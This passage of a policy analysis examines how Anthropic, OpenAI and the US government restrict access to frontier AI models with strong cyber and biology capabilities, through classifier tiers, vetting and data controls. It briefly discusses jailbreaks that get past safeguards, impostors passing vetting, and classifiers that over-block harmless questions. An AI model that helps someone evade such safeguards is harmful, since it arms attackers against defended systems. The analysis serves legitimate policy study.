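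Anthropic could move that quickly partly because it accepted crude safeguards. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology questions will also block most of the dangerous ones, without anyone having to work out exactly which ones are dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* defends starting with a very broad biology classifier on the grounds that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company developed a better one.

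The classifier fired on harmless questions from students and doctors. Anthropic then rewrote its rules to include detailed exceptions for benign uses. By the release of Fable 5.1 in September, the biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic also expected its cyber safeguards to interrupt programmers about 60% less often. Only part of that expected drop came from greater accuracy. The rest came from Anthropic's decision to let the public search for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not allow.

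Ordinary users lose much less when a developer blocks part of a model than when it withholds the whole model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so Fable's stricter safeguards probably explain most of the five-point difference. On a test of scientific research tasks, the later Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

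Unlike withholding a model, this arrangement can be defeated by a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards). Anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers this way gains access to the same model that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the public had no such model to jailbreak.

### Selling the output without the model

A developer can also let customers benefit from a model without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. Users who receive only a patch or a security alert have much less opportunity to do so.

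Since August 2026, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. The product lists each vulnerability with its type, severity and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Customers who want help applying a fix use the models their organisation already has. Anthropic is also working with security companies that will run Mythos 5 inside their own products in the same way.

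This removes the option of asking for an exploit, but a list of vulnerabilities is still dual-use, since the owner can use it to make repairs and an intruder could use it to plan an attack. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns. Ownership may be difficult to check for open-source software, because anyone can download it and many companies may be running it.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

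Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, began with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for a total of roughly 50. Axios's figure of about 40 seems to leave out the named partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and expected the partners to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to run penetration tests.

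In June Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them by how much damage an attack on them could do, regardless of whether they were businesses or research bodies. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is tied much more closely to hazard than a research-only label is, but the hazard is that of leaving the partner undefended.

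Mythos 5 replaced the preview model for these partners on 9 June. A US export-control directive later cut off access, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government approved.

Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose work kept setting off the classifiers on its public Opus and Sonnet models. Until October the program had a single level of access, so an analyst who only wanted to take apart a piece of malware had to apply for the same access as a tester who wanted to write exploits.

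On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two programmes. In a note added to its Glasswing announcement, it said that security teams could now apply for whichever of three tiers best suited their work. Each tier covers the company's most capable models, including new ones as it releases them. Anthropic defines the tiers as follows:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
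| **Defense Access** | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers | None by default for organisations |
| **Red Team Access** | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development and building offensive tools | Testing firms and in-house or government red teams | 75 |
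| **Specialized Access** | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations that can show they have authority to test such systems | 25 |

Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, the top tier. Anthropic expects most such companies to need only Defense Access, and it reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. However, it moved the existing Glasswing members straight into the top tier. They had passed a demanding selection for a different purpose, and many had joined to find and patch flaws in their own software, which is mostly the work of the lower tiers.

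Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reported that Red Team Access still blocks, in real time, anything that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. It said Specialized Access has the fewest blocks.

Price has become a smaller obstacle over the same period. Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview after using their free credits. Anthropic's November product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for the newest version.

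### What happened when Anthropic tested the tiers

Anthropic tested how much the settings change by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It used ten challenges and made five attempts at each, which gives 50 trials for each setting. Help Net Security and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported the same results:

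| Setting | Trials with a block | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **No special access** | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| **Defense Access** | 46, at some point in the trial | 4 |
| **Red Team Access** | 0 | 34 |

With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time. With Red Team Access, it succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts (68%), so that setting placed almost no limit on what it could do in these challenges. (67.6% of 50 is not a whole number, so the figure without safeguards must come from a different number of attempts or a different scoring method.) Anthropic keeps some prohibitions in every tier, which casts doubt on ETV Bharat's claim that the result without safeguards is the result for Specialized Access.

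The results are good evidence that Anthropic can set its classifiers to different levels and that each level has a large effect. They are less precise than they look. If each trial has a chance *f* of getting past the classifiers, the chance that all *n* trials fail to do so is:

(1 − *f*)^*n*

For 50 independent trials, this chance is still 5% when *f* is about 6%. But Anthropic attempted each challenge five times, and attempts at the same challenge probably tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would effectively be only ten trials, and the chance of a clean result would still be 5% when *f* is about 26%. The right upper bound on *f* is presumably between these two figures.

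The four successes with Defense Access also matter, because individuals can hold that tier and Anthropic does not intend it to cover simulated attacks. All four trials that avoided a block succeeded. This could be luck, since four trials in a row would all succeed about 21% of the time at the model's ordinary success rate. Or it may be that easier challenges involve fewer steps that look suspicious, so they are blocked less often.

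The test did not assess vetting, because Anthropic chose the setting itself and nobody had to apply for access. Making the setting more useful to real penetration testers also makes it more useful to impostors. If a criminal gang obtained Red Team Access with forged documents, the classifiers would presumably treat its requests as they treated these trials, and the gang would have a model that completes about two-thirds of such operations.

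The test also does not measure how well the classifiers work against determined misuse. Neither outlet describes any attempt to disguise the requests, divide an operation into innocent-looking pieces or spread it across several accounts. Anthropic separately stress-tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, commissioned two outside organisations to test them, and used automated testing by Gray Swan, another outside company. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This finding is more relevant to an attacker's chances, but it concerns a different model, and its weight depends on how hard the testers looked.

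The test results support the claim that Defense Access exposes far less offensive ability than Red Team Access, but whether either is safe depends on who has it. ETV Bharat reported that the test gave Anthropic confidence that it could share advanced cyber skills safely with more defenders, which goes further than the results do.

The scores for other models explain why Anthropic now grants access by tier instead of restricting one special model. On the same benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, lower than Opus 5.5 without safeguards. If Anthropic had kept restricting only the Mythos models and had released Opus 5.5 without classifiers, the public would have had the model that was better at hacking. Mythos 5.2 later scored 76.3%, the highest of the three.

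### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity verification for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that clear criteria and automated checks should determine who gets access, with stronger verification for riskier capabilities. It reasons that digital infrastructure is already vulnerable, attackers are already experimenting with AI, and the people who need to defend themselves include small organisations that no developer would think to invite. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

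OpenAI's thousands of approved users may be more likely to include someone dangerous than Anthropic's 50 organisations, but the two companies gave access to different things. Most of OpenAI's approved users got its existing models with fewer interruptions. The company limited GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version it had trained to refuse less, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. That version could also take apart compiled software to look for malware and vulnerabilities without the source code. Anthropic gave its approved organisations a model that it considered too dangerous for general release.

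By May, OpenAI had three levels of access to GPT‑5.5: the ordinary model, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI still blocked verified defenders from using GPT‑5.5 to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems.

OpenAI illustrated the difference between the upper two levels with a request to try an exploit on a live website. GPT‑5.5 with looser safeguards declined to attack the site and offered ways for the user to check their own systems. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber wrote a program to identify likely targets from a domain name, attempt the exploit and record the results, then tested it on a deliberately vulnerable local copy. The request named a placeholder address and included no proof that the user had permission to attack it. OpenAI relies on stronger customer verification,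 agreed limits on use and monitoring to compensate for the missing proof.

The cyber models have since become more than permissive versions of the public ones. After OpenAI updated GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that the new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT‑5.5. A gap that small could come from greater skill or from fewer refusals.

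In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier provides general models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol, with safeguards suited to authorised defensive work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for cybersecurity and covers authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Red as covering both offensive tasks and more advanced defensive ones.

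OpenAI's developer page, *Daybreak Red*, describes a tier that requires separate approval. Approved customers select it as a separate model, which by default is GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. OpenAI made that model by further training GPT‑5.6 Sol, which is public, to improve its abilities. Someone who jailbreaks the public model would therefore not get whatever the extra training added. Anthropic's public and restricted versions have the same skills, so its classifiers have more to protect. OpenAI's advantage is limited, though, because GPT‑5.6‑Cyber inherits much of its ability from the public model.

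Axios reported that, days before announcing the new Daybreak tiers, OpenAI also delayed the release of an entire model, Astra, after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. By November, Anthropic's published comparisons listed both GPT‑6 Astra and a GPT‑6 Cyber, which suggests that OpenAI kept separate general and specialised models. GPT‑6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, but each laboratory's score comes from a different set of tasks, so this result can't be compared with Mythos's.

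Anthropic and OpenAI have become more alike since April. Anthropic now accepts individuals for defensive work and tries to answer them within two days, while OpenAI has shown that it will delay a model it considers too capable.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI restricts access to biology capabilities more tightly than access to cyber capabilities. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved institutions can get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder well-intentioned researchers. Scientists without an institution cannot join the program, although independent security researchers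 can verify their identity for cyber work.

Anthropic's plans for biology access became more limited during 2026. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that selected researchers would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its cyber safeguards. By September, the company was instead describing a Life Sciences Verification Program, in which professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. With these safeguards, Anthropic can still block an approved biologist's request for a weapon.

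The company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants when it released Mythos 5.1. By November it was inviting life sciences researchers to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

When public users ask research questions about the life sciences, one of Anthropic's Opus models answers instead of Fable. They may lose a lot as a result. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many medicines, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Anthropic also tested whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that it was more capable than Mythos 5 but still short of the next risk level in Anthropic's safety policy.

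The programmes are separate, so approval in one field does not carry over to the other. This reduces what any one dishonest user can reach. A penetration tester has no obvious need for advanced virology, and a biologist who designs proteins rarely needs an exploit.

### Limits on purpose, user and activity

The programmes all restrict what a customer may use the model for, who may use it and what the model will do, but to different degrees:

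| Programme | Purpose | User | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project Glasswing** | Finding and fixing flaws in important software | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Vulnerability detection, testing of compiled software and penetration testing |
| **Cyber Verification Program** | Security work on the customer's own systems, unless Anthropic approves work for clients | Verified organisations, and individuals in the lowest tier | Different classifier settings for each tier, with some uses banned in all of them |
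| **Claude Security** | Repairing the customer's own code | Any customer on the Enterprise plan | Findings and suggested patches only |
| **Daybreak** | Authorised defence in Blue, and authorised research and testing in Red | Customers with approval for the tier | General models with adjusted safeguards in Blue, specialised models in Red |
| **Life Sciences Verification Program** | Professional research and development | Vetted life scientists | Adjusted biology safeguards, with all others unchanged |
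| **OpenAI's life science programme** | Beneficial work in the life sciences | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed dual-use answers, but none associated with weapons |

Developers can enforce the limits on users and activities by technical means. A login shows which account is making a request, and a classifier can check what activity it involves. Purpose is much harder to check. If the tester at the bank tested a rival bank's payment system, her requests might differ from the ones her employer had approved only in the address. Anthropic's rules allow her to test only systems she has authority to assess, but a classifier usually can't determine who owns a system or whether the owner has agreed.

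A developer can respond by restricting activities more tightly. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, can't tell the model what to do, so their purpose matters less. This approach works for finding and patching flaws, but not for red teams, which have to choose their own targets and methods to be useful to their clients. At higher access tiers, preventing harm therefore depends less on classifiers and more on whether the developer approved the right people.

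## Who qualifies as an approved user, and who decides?

A developer can check an applicant's identity, organisational affiliation, competence to do the work they describe, and purpose in using the model. Documents can largely settle identity and affiliation, and they give fairly good evidence of competence. Purpose is the hardest to check because it concerns the future and the applicant may be the only person who knows it. Bryan Pesta, the professor whom NIH barred from dbGaP, would have passed the first three checks easily.

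| Check | Useful evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | A government ID, matched with a live photograph | A real name does not reveal intent |
| **Affiliation** | A business registration, an institutional email address or a colleague's confirmation | The person may act without the organisation's knowledge |
| **Competence** | Certificates, publications or public credit for finding a software flaw | A skilled person can also do more harm |
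| **Purpose** | A grant, a project plan or a system owner's permission for a test | The plan may be false, or may change after approval |

### What Anthropic asks of security teams

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires more evidence as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. An individual applying for Defense Access, the lowest tier, must provide a physical government ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic does not ask for certificates or other proof of skill at this tier.

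For Red Team Access, which covers writing exploits, the evidence depends on who is applying:

| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Testing firm with recognised credentials** | One of: the authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; a recent credit in that catalogue; full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams; or a testing accreditation |
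| **Smaller testing firm without them** | All of: a business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two testers with certificates in offensive security; and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months |
| **In-house red team** | Proof of the organisation's security programme; the team's name, leader and rough size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and evidence of the team's skill |
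| **Government red team** | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

Anthropic usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot as proof. A criminal inventing a small testing firm would therefore have to wait a year, find two certified testers and forge a client's paperwork. The requirements do less to stop a genuine firm that turns dishonest, or a criminal who buys a genuine firm.

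Most of this evidence concerns affiliation and competence, and the evidence of purpose is weaker. An in-house team confirms for itself that the right people approve its tests. A redacted report shows that a client once hired a firm but doesn't show whom the firm will attack next. Anthropic could ask for the system owner's written permission before every job, but a busy firm may start several jobs a week, and some clients would not want an AI company to know about them.

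A competence requirement, such as a certificate in breaking into networks, admits people who have a plausible reason to want the model, but any dishonest ones would also know how to get the most out of it. The requirement still makes sense if the greatest worry is unskilled attackers, who have the most to gain from a model that supplies the skill.

Anthropic relies partly on approved organisations to vet their own staff. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they carry out background checks, and their administrators can add only people from the team named in the application.

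### Matching the check to the biology tool

In their Nuclear Threat Initiative framework for biological AI tools, Carter and Butchello set different checks for each risk level and type of access:

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: very low** | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
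| **2: low** | A general model trained on many kinds of protein or genome, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| **3: medium** | A model that designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy so that they evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| **4: high** | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

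The requirements for hosted access are one step looser because the host can monitor use. Carter and Butchello suggest that even counting a user's queries could reveal unusual behaviour.

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. To establish that a user has a reason for access, the host confirms their identity more firmly, perhaps by video call, and looks for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. These signs mostly indicate affiliation and competence. The host examines purpose closely only when someone wants to download a level 4 model. It then checks grant documents or the institution's oversight of the project, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

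It makes sense to spend the most effort here, because checking a project takes time and the host cannot take back a download. Even so, the checks are lighter than those of DNA suppliers, which often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval before filling a high-risk order.

The framework also depends on someone assigning the right risk level. Carter and Butchello would raise the level if a model uses newly generated experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. A full assessment would also draw on people who understand how weapons programmes work. Many developers have no access to such people, so they would have to assign the risk level to their tools themselves.

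Carter and Butchello based the framework partly on six case studies, which show how differently organisations control access at present:

- A small foundation that shares datasets has worked mainly with people it already knows, so it has felt no need for formal checks.
- A US national laboratory allows outsiders to use its most integrated systems only at its own facilities, under direct supervision.
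- Another national laboratory built a detailed epidemic model for federal agencies. Its staff run the scenarios an agency requests and brief officials on the results, so the agency never operates the model.
- A small international organisation has a tool that disguises dangerous genetic sequences to test DNA screening. It is considering several tiers of access, based on a user's identity, affiliation and explanation, together with a signed agreement.

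The national laboratories reported few problems with staff or computing, while smaller organisations worried about legal fees and the time needed to verify each user. These interviews are good evidence of what organisations have the resources to do, but not of whether any of the arrangements kept a dangerous person out.

### Restricting data and answers

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controls on the data that biology models learn from. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI system could learn from it:

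| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| **BDL-0** | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| **BDL-1** | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi |
| **BDL-2** | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection |
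| **BDL-3** | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medical treatment |
| **BDL-4** | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains |

Anyone could use BDL-0 data. Controls would tighten at each higher level, and researchers would work with especially sensitive data in a secure research environment similar to UK Biobank's. They would run their code there and could take out only results that had passed a risk check. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous data, the environment would also stop them from exporting the weights. The proposal covers only newly created data and would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

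Some evidence suggests that this could work. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, performed poorly at predicting the effects of changes in human viruses when its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Later training on human viruses improved its predictions. But some models can predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental data that the higher levels mainly cover. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise that well from sequences. They describe the levels as hypotheses that need further testing.

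A developer can also decide which questions each type of user may ask. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) proposes three categories of biological question. Models should always answer questions about ordinary biology, including general questions about risky subjects. They should answer detailed questions about dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, only for verified researchers. They should refuse a very narrow set of questions linked to catastrophe, such as how to get round DNA screening. Biosecurity specialists could get answers to these after extra vetting, to test which dangerous abilities a model still has.

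Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions to test whether models follow this scheme, with 249 in the catastrophic category, 149 in dual-use research and 144 in ordinary biology. A shared standard could also stop people from assembling a dangerous answer by asking different questions of models with different rules. The questions test only how a model responds, so a developer's model could score perfectly even if the developer approves the wrong researchers.

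In cybersecurity, a similar idea called differential access is meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Developers would actively promote low-risk capabilities, share riskier ones with vetted defenders, and restrict the most dangerous to a few. They would choose defenders by how much others depend on them and how securely they could handle the capabilities.

These two criteria can conflict. A rural hospital may badly need help with its security but be unable to protect a powerful account. A developer could instead give access to the hospital's software supplier or security contractor, which would protect the hospital without the hospital having to manage the model. But the hospital would then depend on that company's priorities and prices.

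### Why most rejected applicants may be honest

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. The developer's vetting catches 95% of malicious applicants but also wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. On average it admits 0.5 malicious applicants and rejects about 500 honest ones. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of applicants who are malicious), *c* the share of malicious applicants caught, and *w* the share of honest applicants wrongly rejected. The share of rejected applicants who are malicious is:

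*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

With *b* = 0.1%, *c* = 95% and *w* = 5%, about 1.9% of the people rejected are malicious. The rest are honest, even though the check sounds accurate, because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and it would be unfair for other developers to hold it against the applicant.

The developer could use a stricter check or let rejected applicants reapply. In this table, the stricter check rejects 99% of malicious applicants and 20% of honest ones. The last column assumes that everyone rejected by the original check reapplies once and that the two results are independent.

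| Hypothetical result | Original check | Stricter check | Original check with one reapplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious applicants admitted, on average** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Honest applicants rejected** | 500 | 2,000 | 25 |
| **Malicious share of those rejected** | 1.9% | 0.5% | 27% |

The stricter check rejects about 1,500 more honest people and stops an average of 0.4 more malicious ones, or roughly 3,700 more honest people rejected for each additional malicious applicant stopped. That tradeoff would be absurd for a tool that helps sort security alerts, but might be reasonable for one that could disable a power grid. The power-grid tool would also have far fewer than 10,000 legitimate applicants, so the check would wrongly reject fewer people.

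An average of 0.5 malicious admissions still leaves a 40% chance that at least one of the 10 malicious applicants gets in, if each has an independent 5% chance.

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. A developer can't count the malicious applicants it failed to notice, and few of those it rejects will admit that they meant harm. It could estimate its errors better by reviewing a random sample of rejections and by paying testers to apply under false identities.

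### Who is likely to be shut out

Vetting errors affect some honest applicants more than others. Carter and Butchello's interviewees were concerned that common measures of legitimacy favour people at wealthy, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An applicant from a well-known university passes an affiliation check almost automatically, but a reviewer may never have heard of a new institute in a poorer country, and the institute may lack a good website or a history of grants.

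The rules exclude some applicants outright. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A company with one certified tester also doesn't qualify unless it has one of the recognised credentials, such as a credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic can justify excluding individuals partly on safety grounds, because an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose if one of them misuses the model. But many people find serious flaws while working alone.

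Biologists face similar limits, since OpenAI admits only institutions to its special access programme. Anthropic offers scientists a subscription plan separate from its safety programmes. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, only a principal investigator (the head of a laboratory) or an equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution can qualify. That person can then add the rest of the laboratory, so junior scientists depend on a senior colleague for access.

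Some legitimate scientists may also decide not to apply. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. International users might be reluctant to join a platform run by a US government laboratory.

The rules are clear evidence that some groups can't qualify. The interviews are weaker evidence, because they report experts' concerns without comparing rejection rates. A developer could settle much of the question by publishing its rejection rates by country and by the type and size of organisation.

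### What could make vetting fairer

In biology, hosted access is the most convincing reply to the concern that approval requirements exclude legitimate researchers. Carter and Butchello argue that it can reach more people than an open download, since a small laboratory may lack the computers or expertise to run a model itself. A host can also accept weaker proof of legitimacy. Hosting helps less in cybersecurity, where Anthropic already hosts its access tiers and independent researchers still can't reach the upper ones.

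Cost is another barrier. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access to the company's life sciences model for eligible academic laboratories. This makes the model cheaper for a university laboratory that passes the checks but does not help a scientist without one. Anthropic also offers credits for scientific projects, and any researcher may apply.

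A trusted third party could vet users so that developers don't have to judge every unfamiliar institution themselves. Research funders and scientific networks already know many of their members, and Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could treat membership as evidence that a user is legitimate. One participant in their project proposed that journals set up or support platforms for the tools and data they publish. A shared verifier could also save researchers from proving the same facts to several companies, but if it made a mistake, all of those companies might reject the same person.

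Carter and Butchello also report a request for a human reviewer instead of automated checks alone. A reviewer can ask a researcher to explain an unusual affiliation. But reviewers can also be prejudiced or inconsistent, so they need to follow published criteria and record their reasons.

Rejected applicants to Anthropic's cyber programme can reapply after seven days, and the company recommends this if they have stronger evidence. In the hypothetical example, allowing a second attempt gets almost all the honest applicants admitted and doubles the expected number of malicious ones admitted. In practice, a second attempt would admit fewer additional applicants of both kinds because the two decisions aren't independent. For example, someone rejected for lacking an employer will probably still lack one a week later.

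In a good appeal, a different reviewer would consider evidence that the first check ignored. An independent researcher might offer a record of flaws they have reported and references from the companies that fixed them. This would help honest people more than impostors, whereas repeating the same check gives both another chance. At present, Anthropic itself judges any new application.

### The US government's intervention

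On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order also called for a classified benchmark of cyber capability and early access for trusted government partners (Lemon, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Is Strategic, Not Merely Deregulatory*). It presented the assessments as voluntary. Section 3(c) expressly avoided authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

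Within two weeks, the government had nonetheless forced two models off the market. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline only days after releasing them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. American customers lost access too, perhaps because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

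On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would release GPT‑5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20 at first, and OpenAI did not name them. Hours later, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Fable 5 remained offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. This makes more sense if officials cared about who the users were and not just what the models could do, because they could examine a short list of Mythos customers but not the whole public. Both Fable and GPT‑5.6 Sol later became available to the public.

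*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC report, cited two unnamed people who said the administration was now choosing which companies could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described a transfer of power from technology companies to the government. The official's denial and these reports may differ mainly over what counts as approval, since a company that has seen a rival's model go offline may not feel free to refuse an official request.

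### Developers, officials or the law

Developers can argue that they know their models best and can respond fastest. They see how approved customers behave and can loosen a classifier that blocks too much, while an official may see only an application. OpenAI told the Associated Press that government approval of customers should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give people defending against biological threats a meaningful advantage, which it can't do if they are waiting for permission.

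Developers have a conflict of interest in approving users because they also sell the access. CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major business customers among those allowed to use their most powerful models. A large customer may well be a good choice, since many people depend on its software, but the developer has a financial reason to approve it even if it is a poor one.

The administration's best argument is that attacks on power or water systems concern the whole country, so a private company shouldn't decide alone how much risk to take. Intelligence agencies may also know that a respectable-looking applicant is a front for a foreign state, which a developer can't learn from a business registry. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic's chief executive of alarming officials but accepted that there was "some truth"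 in the warnings about Mythos.

Government involvement could also help defenders whom developers overlook. An opinion piece in The Blaze credited the June order with expanding defensive AI tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, though that does not establish whether these organisations received useful tools.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, disputed the case for acting against Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of research on the model by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the directive took a tool from honest users without denying much to attackers. Officials might have had classified evidence that he had not seen, but outsiders can't judge unpublished evidence.

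Advocates of regulation would keep a role for the government but base it on law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing users company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a mandatory permit system without authority from an existing or new statute. The NYU centre thought the June order's benchmark could be the basis for such a system, because it could be used to determine when a model was dangerous enough to need review.

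Parts of the process would probably have to stay secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed security tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. A law could publish the criteria for users, set a deadline for decisions and provide an independent appeal. It would have to leave the details flexible, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reorganised their access tiers within months of creating them.

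Critics of concentrated access object to a short list, no matter who draws it up, because the companies on it can find flaws in their own products before competitors can, and whoever controls it can reward friends. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* welcomed the order's rejection of licensing but raised concerns about the government selecting "trusted partners". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a licensing regime in practice, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT‑5.6.

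This objection is strongest for ordinary defensive work, where presumably few applicants are malicious and many small organisations need help. It is weaker for attacks on critical systems, because very few people have a legitimate reason to test those systems and the government's special knowledge matters most there. Developers could reasonably verify ordinary defenders under published criteria, while officials help review the few applicants who want the most dangerous capabilities. Someone independent of both should hear appeals.

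### The rules by December 2026

Anthropic's programme already divides the work roughly this way, though without an independent appeal. The company handles the lower tiers itself and involves the US government only in reviews for Specialized Access. Applicants for that tier must also list the work they can't do with Red Team Access.

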